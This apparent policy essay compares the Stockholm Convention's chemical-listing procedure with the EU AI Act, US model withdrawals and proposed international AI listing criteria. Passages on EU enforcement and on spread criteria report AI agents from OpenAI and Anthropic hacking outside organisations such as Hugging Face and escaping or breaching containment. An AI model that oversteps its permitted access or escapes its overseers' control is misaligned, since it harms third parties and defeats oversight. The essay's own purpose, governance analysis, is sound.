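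Comparing Stockholm with Rotterdam doesn't show how much of Stockholm's better record comes from its voting rule. The two treaties differ in both voting and opt-outs, and most Stockholm listings have needed no vote. The treaties also cover different chemicals. Asbestos is a mineral and could never qualify as a persistent organic pollutant, and several of the pesticides blocked under Rotterdam are still widely used. Their reviews also start differently, since Rotterdam generally requires governments in two regions to have already banned or severely restricted a chemical.

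Some governments think a Rotterdam listing harms exporters more than its legal effect suggests. In 2025 several developing countries worried that private certification schemes would treat a listing as grounds for banning a pesticide. Observers replied that the major schemes already classed the chemicals being discussed as hazardous. If the governments are right, some of the resistance to listing comes from how buyers use the list, and a different voting rule would not remove that concern.

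Pentachlorophenol is the clearest case in which the voting rule made a difference. Under the Rotterdam Convention's rule, India's objection alone would have kept it off the list in 2015.

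## How long a listing takes and what the lists miss

The Conference has so far listed every chemical the Committee recommended. The Stockholm Convention website's table of additions has 25 entries, nine from 2009 and 16 from the eight Conferences since. With the original 12, that makes 37 chemicals or groups of chemicals. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 22 additions in its report on the Committee's 2025 meeting, but that figure seems to leave out the three chemicals the Conference had added a few months earlier.

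The record of 25 out of 25 is less impressive because a government that dislikes a listing can ask for exemptions or stay out of it, and so has less reason to fight the decision. Still, a recommendation from the Committee has nearly guaranteed a listing. The open questions are how long the ban takes and whether any government nominates the chemical at all.

### From screening to binding law

The table covers nine chemicals: the seven that the Conference has listed since 2022, plus a fast case, endosulfan, and a slow one, the short-chain chlorinated paraffins. It measures time from the meeting at which the Committee passed each chemical at screening. Chemicals are nominated a few months before that meeting (four months for the brominated dioxins).

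| Chemical | Passed screening | Recommended | Listed | In force for most parties | Screening to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endosulfan | 2008 | 2010 | 2011 | October 2012 | About 4 years |
| UV-328 | January 2021 | September 2022 | May 2023 | February 2025 | 4 years 1 month |
| Chlorpyrifos | January 2022 | September 2024 | May 2025 | December 2026 | 4 years 11 months |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs) | January 2022 | September 2024 | May 2025 | December 2026 | 4 years 11 months |
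| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (LC-PFCAs) | January 2022 | September 2024 | May 2025 | December 2026 | 4 years 11 months |
| Methoxychlor | 2019 | January 2022 | May 2023 | February 2025 | Over 5 years |
| Dechlorane Plus | 2019 | September 2022 | May 2023 | February 2025 | Over 5 years |
| PFHxS | 2017 | 2019 | June 2022 | November 2023 | About 6 years |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | 2016 | May 2017 | December 2018 | About 12 years |

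Listing a chemical takes a median of 4 years and 11 months, with a range of about 4 to 12 years. The median is the same for the seven recent listings alone.

For the three chemicals listed in 2025, the Committee's review took two years and eight months. The Conference met seven months later, the UN took another seven months to notify the parties, and the parties then had a year to opt out. The review therefore accounts for a little over half of the total time, and the steps after it take almost 27 months.

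Some of that wait looks avoidable. The UN also took about seven months in 2013 and 2015, but it needed less than four in 2009. At that pace, the latest listings would have taken effect in August 2026 instead of December.

The outliers were slow for different reasons. The short-chain paraffins spent ten of their twelve years in the Committee. PFHxS, which Norway had proposed, passed screening at the thirteenth meeting, according to the decision on InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. The Committee recommended listing it two years later, but the pandemic then reduced the Conference's 2021 session to an online meeting on urgent business, which delayed the listing. The Committee recommended listing methoxychlor in January 2022, too late to give governments six months' notice before the Conference met that June, so the decision was put off until 2023.

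Endosulfan was among the fastest chemicals to be listed despite determined opposition, because the Committee voted at all three stages instead of waiting for consensus. UV-328 went through three Committee meetings in 20 months, faster than the normal calendar allows, because the pandemic pushed two of the meetings into January.

### The shortest possible calendar

The Committee normally meets once a year, in September or October, and decides on screening, the risk profile and the recommendation at separate meetings, so the review takes at least two years. The Conference meets in the spring of odd-numbered years and needs six months' notice of a proposed listing. If the Committee makes its recommendation in September of an even-numbered year, the Secretariat has about a month to send that notice.

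DBDPE and TBPH, the two flame retardants nominated in 2026, are on the fast version of this schedule. If both passed screening in September 2026, the Committee could recommend them in autumn 2028 and the Conference could list them in spring 2029. CDX also expects the review of TBPH to take at least three years. If the UN sent notice of the listings as quickly as it did in 2009, they would bind most parties in late summer 2030, about four years after screening.

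A chemical that the Committee first screens in autumn 2027 would start one year later than one screened in autumn 2026, but finish two years later. The Committee could make its recommendation by autumn 2029, but the next Conference would be in spring 2031.

Some candidates therefore have a spare year. The Committee spent an extra year on each of the three chemicals listed in 2025, and all three still reached the earliest Conference possible. The brominated dioxins had no spare year, so the deferral in 2025 moved their earliest possible listing from 2027 to 2029. The two-year evaluation of controls that some members want would not delay listing for a chemical screened in an odd-numbered year, but would delay it by two years for any other.

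On the same timetable, the 2027 Conference will have no new chemical to add, for the first time since 2009, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin expected. The Stockholm Convention's announcement of the Conference, in Panama City from 19 to 30 April 2027, does not give an agenda. But even if the Committee adopted the dioxin profile in September 2026, it could not evaluate controls until its 2027 meeting, after the Conference.

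The deferral only partly explains why the Conference's agenda was empty. One disagreement was enough to empty it because there were so few nominations. The Bulletin's history of the Committee records only one new proposal, for the dioxins, passing screening between January 2022 and the end of 2025.

An AI agreement could hardly work on this timetable. The Committee screened chlorpyrifos ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its listing takes effect in December 2026.

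### How many chemicals are missing

Scheringer and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Persistent Organic Pollutants Should We Expect?*, checked 93,144 organic chemicals against the Convention's screening criteria, using measured properties where available and computer estimates otherwise. They found 510 chemicals that exceeded the thresholds, nearly all of which contained chlorine, bromine or fluorine. Allowing for errors in the property data, they estimated the true number at between 190 and 1,200. Weber reports 574 potential pollutants from a similar search, well within that range.

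Many of the 510 probably don't matter much at present. Only ten were produced in high volumes, and 249 were pre-registered in the EU, a step companies took to keep making or importing a substance. Chemical inventories include many substances that nobody sells. In 2025 the International Council of Chemical Associations told the Committee that its database had 13,375 chemicals linked to plastics, of which it had verified 4,549 as additives in commercial use. Some of the others may also be in use but unverified, so the true number could be higher.

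These searches can also miss chemicals, because a computer can compare a half-life with a threshold but can't easily assess the other evidence that Annex D allows. A search based only on numerical thresholds could easily have rejected chlorpyrifos.

Since 2011 the Conference has added an average of two entries per meeting, or about one a year. At that rate, listing even the low estimate of 190 chemicals would take nearly two centuries. Comparing entries with chemicals is somewhat unfair, because one entry can cover hundreds of related compounds, and some of the chemicals that Scheringer and colleagues flagged may now fall under a group listing. But the gap is too large for the present kind of group listing to close soon.

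### Replacing one flame retardant with another

A manufacturer that can no longer use a chemical usually wants a replacement that works in the same product with the same equipment. The easiest choice is often a chemically similar compound, which is likely to share the harmful properties of the original. A flame retardant, for example, has to survive the heat of plastics processing and then years of use, so it needs some of the same stability that makes it persist in the environment.

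The Convention has listed brominated flame retardants in several rounds. Factories produced up to 1.5 million tonnes of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) between 1970 and 2005, according to Daily Baltic's *Banned flame retardants still expose Europeans to toxic chemicals* (2026). In 2009 the Conference listed the PBDEs with four to seven bromine atoms. It listed decaBDE, which has ten, in 2017, and that listing took effect in December 2018, more than eight years after the first listing did. During those years the Convention banned the lighter PBDEs but did not control decaBDE, a possible source of them. Heavier PBDEs can lose bromine atoms in the environment and turn into lighter ones, which may be more toxic.

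DBDPE then took over much of decaBDE's market. Both molecules have two heavily brominated rings, linked by an oxygen atom in decaBDE and by a pair of carbon atoms in DBDPE. TBPH, which has a rather different structure, has also replaced brominated chemicals that the Convention bans. Neither DBDPE nor TBPH can come under control before 2030, so manufacturers will have been able to switch from one brominated compound to the next for two decades without breaching the Convention, although national laws have stopped some of them.

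The replacements may not all be as bad as the chemicals they replaced. Fish absorb little TBPH from their food, so it may be an improvement. The case for DBDPE is weaker, because the EU has already found it very persistent and very bioaccumulative. Companies adopted both replacements on a large scale before the Committee looked at them.

There are examples besides flame retardants. Companies replaced PFOS with PFHxS in many applications. The Conference listed PFOS in 2009 but did not list PFHxS until 2022. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *18th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2022) reports that Jianxin Hu, then the member from China, warned that many alternatives to UV-328 were themselves potential POPs. He wanted the Committee to avoid having to phase out those alternatives later.

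The Committee has little power to prevent this. When it evaluates controls, it can assess the risks of alternatives, but it doesn't approve them, and a company can choose one the Committee never considered. Group listings help when the replacement belongs to the same chemical family. A group listing for diphenyl ethers would not have covered DBDPE, which lacks the oxygen atom that would make it an ether.

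### The case for acting on persistence alone

Some scientists would solve much of this problem by dropping most of the tests. Cousins and colleagues argue in *Why Is High Persistence Alone a Major Cause of Concern?* (2019) that governments should restrict highly persistent chemicals without waiting for evidence of accumulation or toxicity.

If companies release a chemical at a steady rate, the amount in the environment rises until as much breaks down each year as enters. It levels off at the annual release multiplied by the half-life in years and divided by 0.69. That is about nine months' worth of releases for a half-life of six months, about 14 years' worth for a half-life of ten years, and about 144 years' worth for a half-life of a century.

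The time needed to undo a mistake grows in the same way. After releases stop, the amount takes 3.3 half-lives to fall by 90%, which is 20 months for the first chemical, 33 years for the second and more than three centuries for the third. If toxicologists discover an unexpected effect of the third chemical, a ban will do little for anyone alive at the time.

The Convention's criteria can miss a long-lasting chemical that builds up in water rather than in animals. Trifluoroacetic acid, which forms when certain refrigerants and pesticides break down, lasts for an extremely long time and spreads easily in water. But it accumulates very little in animals, so it would probably have trouble meeting the bioaccumulation criterion, however much of it builds up in lakes and groundwater.

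One objection to banning every persistent substance is that persistence isn't a kind of harm. Many plastics last for decades because people want durable pipes and cables, and some very stable substances may never hurt anyone. A treaty that banned them all would need a great many exemptions, and the Conference already struggles with the ones it has. A persistent chemical that stays where someone put it is also a matter for the national government rather than a treaty.

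Both sides have a point, and much depends on the chemical's half-life. If its half-life in soil is six months, the Convention's threshold, most of the pollution is gone within two years of a ban, so there is time to wait for evidence of harm. If the half-life is a century, waiting is very risky, at least when companies release large amounts of the chemical. EU chemicals law already takes a position in between, since high persistence and high bioaccumulation together were enough for the EU to act on TBPH.

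### Evidence that listing reduces pollution

Results reported in 2025 under the Convention's global monitoring plan showed that concentrations of many POPs were falling or holding steady around the world. The plan relies mainly on samples of air and of human milk and blood. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) took the results as a sign that countries were implementing the treaty successfully.

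The trend is clearer for the older chemicals than for the newer ones. At the Committee's 2025 meeting, an observer from Norway described clear downward trends for old POPs and wondered how to divide a limited budget between them and new ones that cost more to track. Tom Harner of Canada, who co-chairs the plan's coordination group, said that levels sometimes rise, as with PFOS and PFOA in the Arctic and PCBs in some areas. By then, PFOS had been listed for 16 years and PCBs since the beginning.

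The data also vary by country. Harner's co-chair, Vincent Madadi of Kenya, said that many developing countries had completed only three rounds of sampling in people, too few to establish a trend. A fall in the global figures may therefore mostly reflect changes in richer countries, which have measured for longest. Analysis can also be slow. Laboratories needed a year just to analyse the baseline for chlorinated paraffins.

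Even when a fall in a chemical's levels is well measured, it is hard to credit to the treaty, because production often stopped before the listing. The Stockholm Convention website's notes on the nine chemicals listed in 2009 report no current production or use of chlordecone. They also say that most countries had given up hexabromobiphenyl and that the main producers of pentachlorobenzene had stopped making it decades ago. Two more of the nine, alpha- and beta-HCH, were unwanted by-products of making the insecticide lindane. Levels of such chemicals would probably have fallen without a listing, though the listing stops anyone in a country bound by it from starting production again.

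People can also remain exposed to chemicals long after they are banned, as with PBDEs in Europe. Europe banned most of the hazardous PBDEs about 20 years ago, before the Convention listed any of them. According to a large review described by Daily Baltic, they are becoming less common in outdoor air and surface water, but people still encounter them in household dust, old electronics, sofas and black plastic food containers. The European Food Safety Authority considers them a continuing risk to people of all ages. Outdoor monitoring alone might therefore miss the exposure that continues inside homes.

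The Convention may have contributed to this. Its 2009 listings of PBDEs included an exemption that let countries recycle articles containing them, and recycling can carry old flame retardants into new products. Old equipment poses a similar problem with PCBs. Parties were supposed to stop using PCBs in equipment by 2025 and to manage the contaminated equipment safely by 2028, but by the 2025 Conference they seemed unlikely to meet either goal.

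Production figures would be a better test of the treaty than concentrations, because production responds to a ban within a year or two. Comparing countries that accepted a listing with countries that didn't would also help, but governments tend to stay out of the listings that would cost them most, so the two groups differ from the start.

But production figures can also be misleading. When the Committee evaluated controls on Dechlorane Plus in 2022, the only known remaining manufacturer was in China, and a Chinese observer said that production would cease in 2026. China had not accepted the listing by May 2026, so the Convention did not require it to end production. If concentrations fall over the next decade, the cause will be a Chinese decision to stop production, which the Committee's review may well have prompted.

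## How AI models and capabilities are added to controlled lists today

No treaty lists AI models the way the Stockholm Convention lists chemicals. The closest working equivalent is the class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models to this class without new legislation.

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act has a systemic-risk class for some general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, like the language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The developer of a model in this class must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can still sell the model, so joining the class has much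 milder consequences than a listing in Annex A of the Stockholm Convention.

### How a model enters the EU's class

A model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act's recital 111 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*). Because testing every new model against that definition would be slow, the Act presumes that a model meets it if training it took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026).

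Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. Developers have to count the computing for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data as well as for the main training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

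Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before its training is finished. If the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission rejects arguments that are not well supported, and the model then stays in the class. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under the Convention the supporters of a listing have to show that harm is likely. The EU's approach seems fair when the result is a duty to test and report, but it would be harder to defend if the result were a ban.

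The weakness of this route is that it relies on developers' own reports. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking them to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A chemical company can't nominate its own product under the Convention, but it has often been the only source of information about how much of the product it makes and what customers use it for.

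### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also add a model that used less compute, if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must take seven criteria from Annex XIII into account:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as estimated cost or energy use
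- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end-users

This route can cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train. But Annex XIII is much looser than the Convention's screening criteria in Annex D. A chemical has to meet all four of those criteria, while the Commission makes an overall assessment in which no single Annex XIII item is essential. In this respect Annex XIII is closer to Annex F, which lists what the Review Committee considers when it weighs controls.

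The two criteria on users are the closest equivalent to the Convention's long-range transport criterion, since they concern how far a product spreads. They are also the easiest to measure, at least for a model that people reach through an account. People can run an open-weight model on their own computers without registering, so the count could miss many of its users. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an external study on this subject, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

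The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date. After a designation, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and needs "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission keeps the model in the class, the developer can ask again six months later. The developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Convention has no comparable route, so removing a chemical when the evidence changes requires another amendment by the Conference.

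### The scientific panel

A panel of independent experts can tell the European Commission that it has overlooked a model. Article 90 of the EU AI Act allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The implementing regulation requires at least a simple majority to send one, or 31 votes if all 60 members take part.

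The EU panel can issue an alert about a model even if neither the developer nor the Commission wants to discuss it. The Convention's Review Committee can't raise a chemical on its own, so it could not take up the siloxanes when the EU decided against nominating them. But the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and Article 90 gives the panel no way to appeal if it doesn't. By contrast, a government whose chemical the Committee sets aside can take the matter to the Conference.

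The panel's members are also formally more independent. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months, most work in universities, and no country can have more than three nationals on the panel, according to the European Commission. They include citizens of the United States, China and Canada. However, the Commission chose them, and it is also the body they are supposed to alert.

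The scientific panel started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that, in July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models until August 2026, when it would gain full investigative powers. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel therefore could not send alerts for ten of the twelve months they were meant to cover.

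On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control, and it then supplied questions for the Commission to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work but mentions no qualified alert. So far the panel's influence seems to have come through ordinary advice.

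### Changing the threshold

Under Article 51, the European Commission must amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". It does this through a delegated act, a type of regulation it adopts under powers given to it by the legislators. The Commission explained in an earlier set of questions and answers that it could also add thresholds or benchmarks.

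Article 97 of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure. The European Commission consults experts named by each member state, adopts a delegated act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. No single member state can block a change or opt out of it.

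The Commission can rewrite the Annex XIII criteria in the same way. Rewriting the Stockholm Convention's criteria, which protect governments against unwelcome listings, would require consensus. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council provide that protection.

In practice the threshold has not changed. France and Germany pushed for a higher one in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, and the Commission planned to brief member states that September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now sits on the panel, also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold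 a looming test*). Legislators then amended other parts of the Act, but the threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026.

Deciding what to do is therefore the slow part, since a delegated act could have taken effect within three to six months. There are also reasons to revise the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But the class is meant to single out the most advanced models, and more models exceed a fixed threshold as developers use more compute, which is a reason to raise it.

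The difficulty comes from defining the class relative to the most advanced models. The Convention's criteria would still cover DDT if someone invented a worse insecticide. A model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack in 2024 can still do so in 2026, but it could leave the EU's class if the Commission raised the threshold to follow the leading models. A relative definition keeps the number of regulated companies manageable, but it is poorly suited to a danger that stays the same as newer models appear.

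### The first enforcement cases

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Before then, it relied on technical discussions with companies and planned to use formal powers where discussions weren't enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

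The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test within weeks. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

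It is uncertain whether the Act applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. The European Commission can publish its own interpretation, but it acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

The Convention's exception for laboratory research does little harm, because a few grams of a chemical in a laboratory mostly stay there. A similar exception for AI would fail to cover some of the most serious incidents so far, and so would an agreement that listed models only when developers released them.

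The table compares the two procedures at each step.

| Step | Stockholm Convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a case | A party nominates a chemical | The developer notifies the Commission, or the Commission acts on its own initiative or after a panel alert |
| Test | Persistence, bioaccumulation, transport and adverse effects, all required | High impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or an overall assessment of seven criteria |
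| Expert review | 31 government-designated experts review each chemical at three stages | 60 experts can advise or send alerts, but no model needs their approval |
| Weighing costs and alternatives | Required before a recommendation | No separate step |
| Decision | Conference of the Parties, by consensus or a three-fourths vote | The Commission |
| Who is bound | Parties that have not opted out, or that have opted in | Developers throughout the EU market |
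| Challenge | A party can appeal to the Conference if the Committee sets a chemical aside | The developer can contest the classification, seek reassessment or go to court |
| Changing the criteria | Consensus of all parties | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |

The EU can skip most of the Convention's steps because its members have already given up the right to refuse. The Commission's decisions bind companies directly, and a court can enforce them. An international agreement would start without any of this, so it could copy the two-week notification much more easily than the Commission's power to designate.

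### Withdrawing models without published criteria

The United States has acted faster, and without a public test. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the US legal publication Lawfare, nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

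A department with broad powers can stop a model on the day it learns of a problem, which is attractive to a government facing an urgent danger. The Convention takes a median of almost five years to bring a chemical under control, and even the EU's procedure works best for dangers that somebody has thought to measure.

Without published criteria, other developers can't tell which features of a model would lead to the same order. Outsiders also can't check whether the two models were more dangerous than those that stayed on sale, or whether anything about them had changed by July. The government may have had good answers, but another country would have to take them on trust, and few would sign a treaty that let a foreign department decide this way.

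A temporary emergency power combined with published criteria could keep much of the speed. The department could withdraw a model first, but would then have to show within a fixed time that the model met the criteria. Nineteen days would be short for a full evaluation, but probably long enough to publish the reasons for the order.

### Proposals for an international body

Several proposals would set international limits, though most describe the limits in more detail than how to change them. The most specific is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Inspectors would track AI chips to check that countries complied.

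The ban would start at a tenth of the compute at which the EU's class begins, and would prohibit what the EU only regulates. The draft also has a clause for revising its terms, which it needs more than the EU does because a fixed cap protects less each time developers find a more efficient way to train. The cap would have to come down over the years, whereas governments in the EU have pressed to raise the threshold there. Countries with leading AI companies would have to keep agreeing to tighter limits on those companies.

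Other proposals start from prohibited outcomes. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and AI experts called for international "red lines" against unacceptable AI risks, according to *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*, a digest from the German internet industry association eco. A red line can stay the same for longer than a compute threshold, since a ban on helping people make biological weapons doesn't depend on how developers train their models. Someone still has to decide which models cross the line, and the Convention has a procedure for making that kind of decision about chemicals.

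Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the letter to EU leaders asked them to support it. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and makes non-binding recommendations. If the new board worked the same way, it could suggest a revised threshold quickly, but each government would still have to adopt it. The EU is also seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Uuk, the EU hopes the results of the November 2026 US midterm elections have made a pact more likely.

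Few writers, if any, have proposed the Stockholm Convention as a model for AI. A more common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders suggested it in 2023. The comparison is useful for working out how to check that countries obey a limit, but less useful for deciding when a limit should cover a new capability, because the materials nuclear inspectors look for have changed little in decades.

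### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked them to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and to produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Military uses are outside the panel's remit.

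The panel's mandate does not include listing. It can report that models have gained a dangerous ability, but it doesn't test individual models against treaty criteria or recommend controls on them, and the UN has no list to add them to. The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change much more than the Convention's Review Committee. Its reports could give a government evidence for proposing a limit on some capability, but the government would have to find another body to consider the proposal.

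## Writing listing criteria for AI capabilities and model classes

Governments that wanted an international list for AI would first have to decide whether to list named models, classes of model or dangerous capabilities, and each choice would miss something.

### Models, classes or capabilities

A named model is the easiest entry to understand, but the name gives little information about what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An entry for Mythos alone would leave out Fable, which has the same underlying abilities, while an entry for both would not account for the safeguards. Names also go out of date quickly. The card is dated 1 September 2026, and a card for Mythos 5.2 followed on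 9 November, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

A class defined by measurable features, such as all models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, covers models that nobody has built yet. The listing of medium-chain chlorinated paraffins also defines a class by measurable features. But such a class can include many harmless models and leave out a dangerous one that lacks the chosen feature.

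A criterion based on capability describes the danger directly. Anthropic's safety policy has several such thresholds, including CB-1 for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The threshold applies to a model however its developer trained it. But someone has to test each model, and testers can disagree about what counts as significant help.

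The wording of a capability is also hard to get right the first time. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI-accelerated research after readers found the language unclear. It later reworded CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old wording covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording covers only models that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the first version and not the second. A company can correct its wording in weeks, but governments might be unable to correct a definition if amending it required consensus.

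A sensible agreement would list capabilities, use a broad class to decide which models developers must test for them, and keep a register of the models found to have them. The register would work like the Convention's indicative lists of fluorinated compounds. The legal duty would come from the listed capability, so a developer couldn't escape it by renaming a model.

### Four tests modelled on Annex D

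In this design, a government would nominate a capability and name at least one model that appears to have it. The nomination would identify the model's weights (its trained parameters), the forms in which the developer offers it, and the tools it had during testing, much as an Annex D nomination describes a chemical's structure and breakdown products.

The table gives an AI counterpart for each of the four Annex D criteria. As in Annex D, a nomination would have to meet all four, but either kind of evidence would be enough for each.

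| Criterion and its Annex D counterpart | Numerical test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (adverse effects) | One misuse or failure could kill 1,000 people | A serious incident, or expert analysis showing the potential for comparable damage |
| Spread (long-range transport) | More than 10,000 registered business users, including some outside the developer's country | Downloadable or stolen weights, or harm abroad from a model still on its developer's computers |
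| Difficulty of reversal (persistence) | The developer could not shut down every copy within 30 days | Published or stolen weights, or harm that would continue after a shutdown |
| Measurable ability (bioaccumulation) | People with the model succeed at a relevant task at least twice as often as people without it | Expert testing, results from closely similar models, or evidence of real use |

These criteria are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. The figure of 10,000 business users comes from the EU's AI Act. The 1,000 deaths, the 30 days and the doubling are invented examples of the kind of numbers the criteria could use.

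Annex D sets no numerical threshold for harm, but an AI list would probably need one. Almost any capable model can help someone commit fraud, for example, so without a minimum level of severity the list could expand to cover ordinary crime.

The criterion for spread also has to work differently for AI. An AI agent can attack a computer abroad without leaving its developer's data centre, whereas a chemical must physically reach another country to do harm there. A criterion that counted only users would have missed the attacks in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations in this way.

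Open-weight models are the clearest case of difficult reversal, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A company can usually switch off a hosted model, which runs only on its own computers. The table counts lasting harm as well as copies of the model, because otherwise a hosted model that could help start an epidemic would fail the criterion and stay off the list. The drawback is that the epidemic would count towards both severity and reversal, much as the toxicity of chlorpyrifos counted towards two criteria in 2022.

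The distinction between open and hosted models could be more useful later, when governments choose controls. They could ban publishing the weights of a model with a listed capability but let companies offer the model through supervised accounts. This would resemble the choice between elimination and restriction in the Convention's annexes.

Bioaccumulation has no natural equivalent in AI, so the table replaces it with a measurement of the ability itself, which is the hardest of the four to do well.

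### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute is easy to state, and a developer knows it before the model is tested, but it has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in December, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

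Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said at the same time that a 10^26 threshold could miss some highly capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient.

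In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, backslashN (2026) says that the figures include training after the initial stage. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a statement about most models does not rule out that the strongest ones used more compute. If they did, a threshold of 10^26 would still cover the best models but miss some that are only slightly behind.

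Even a well-chosen compute threshold would become outdated as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later, and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. A fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would stop covering new models of that ability after about 15 months.

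Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer when it answers a question. The training total doesn't include the compute this takes. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws around the scale of initial training while leading companies were turning to this alternative.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text before its developer trains it further to be a useful assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss alone makes a poor limit.

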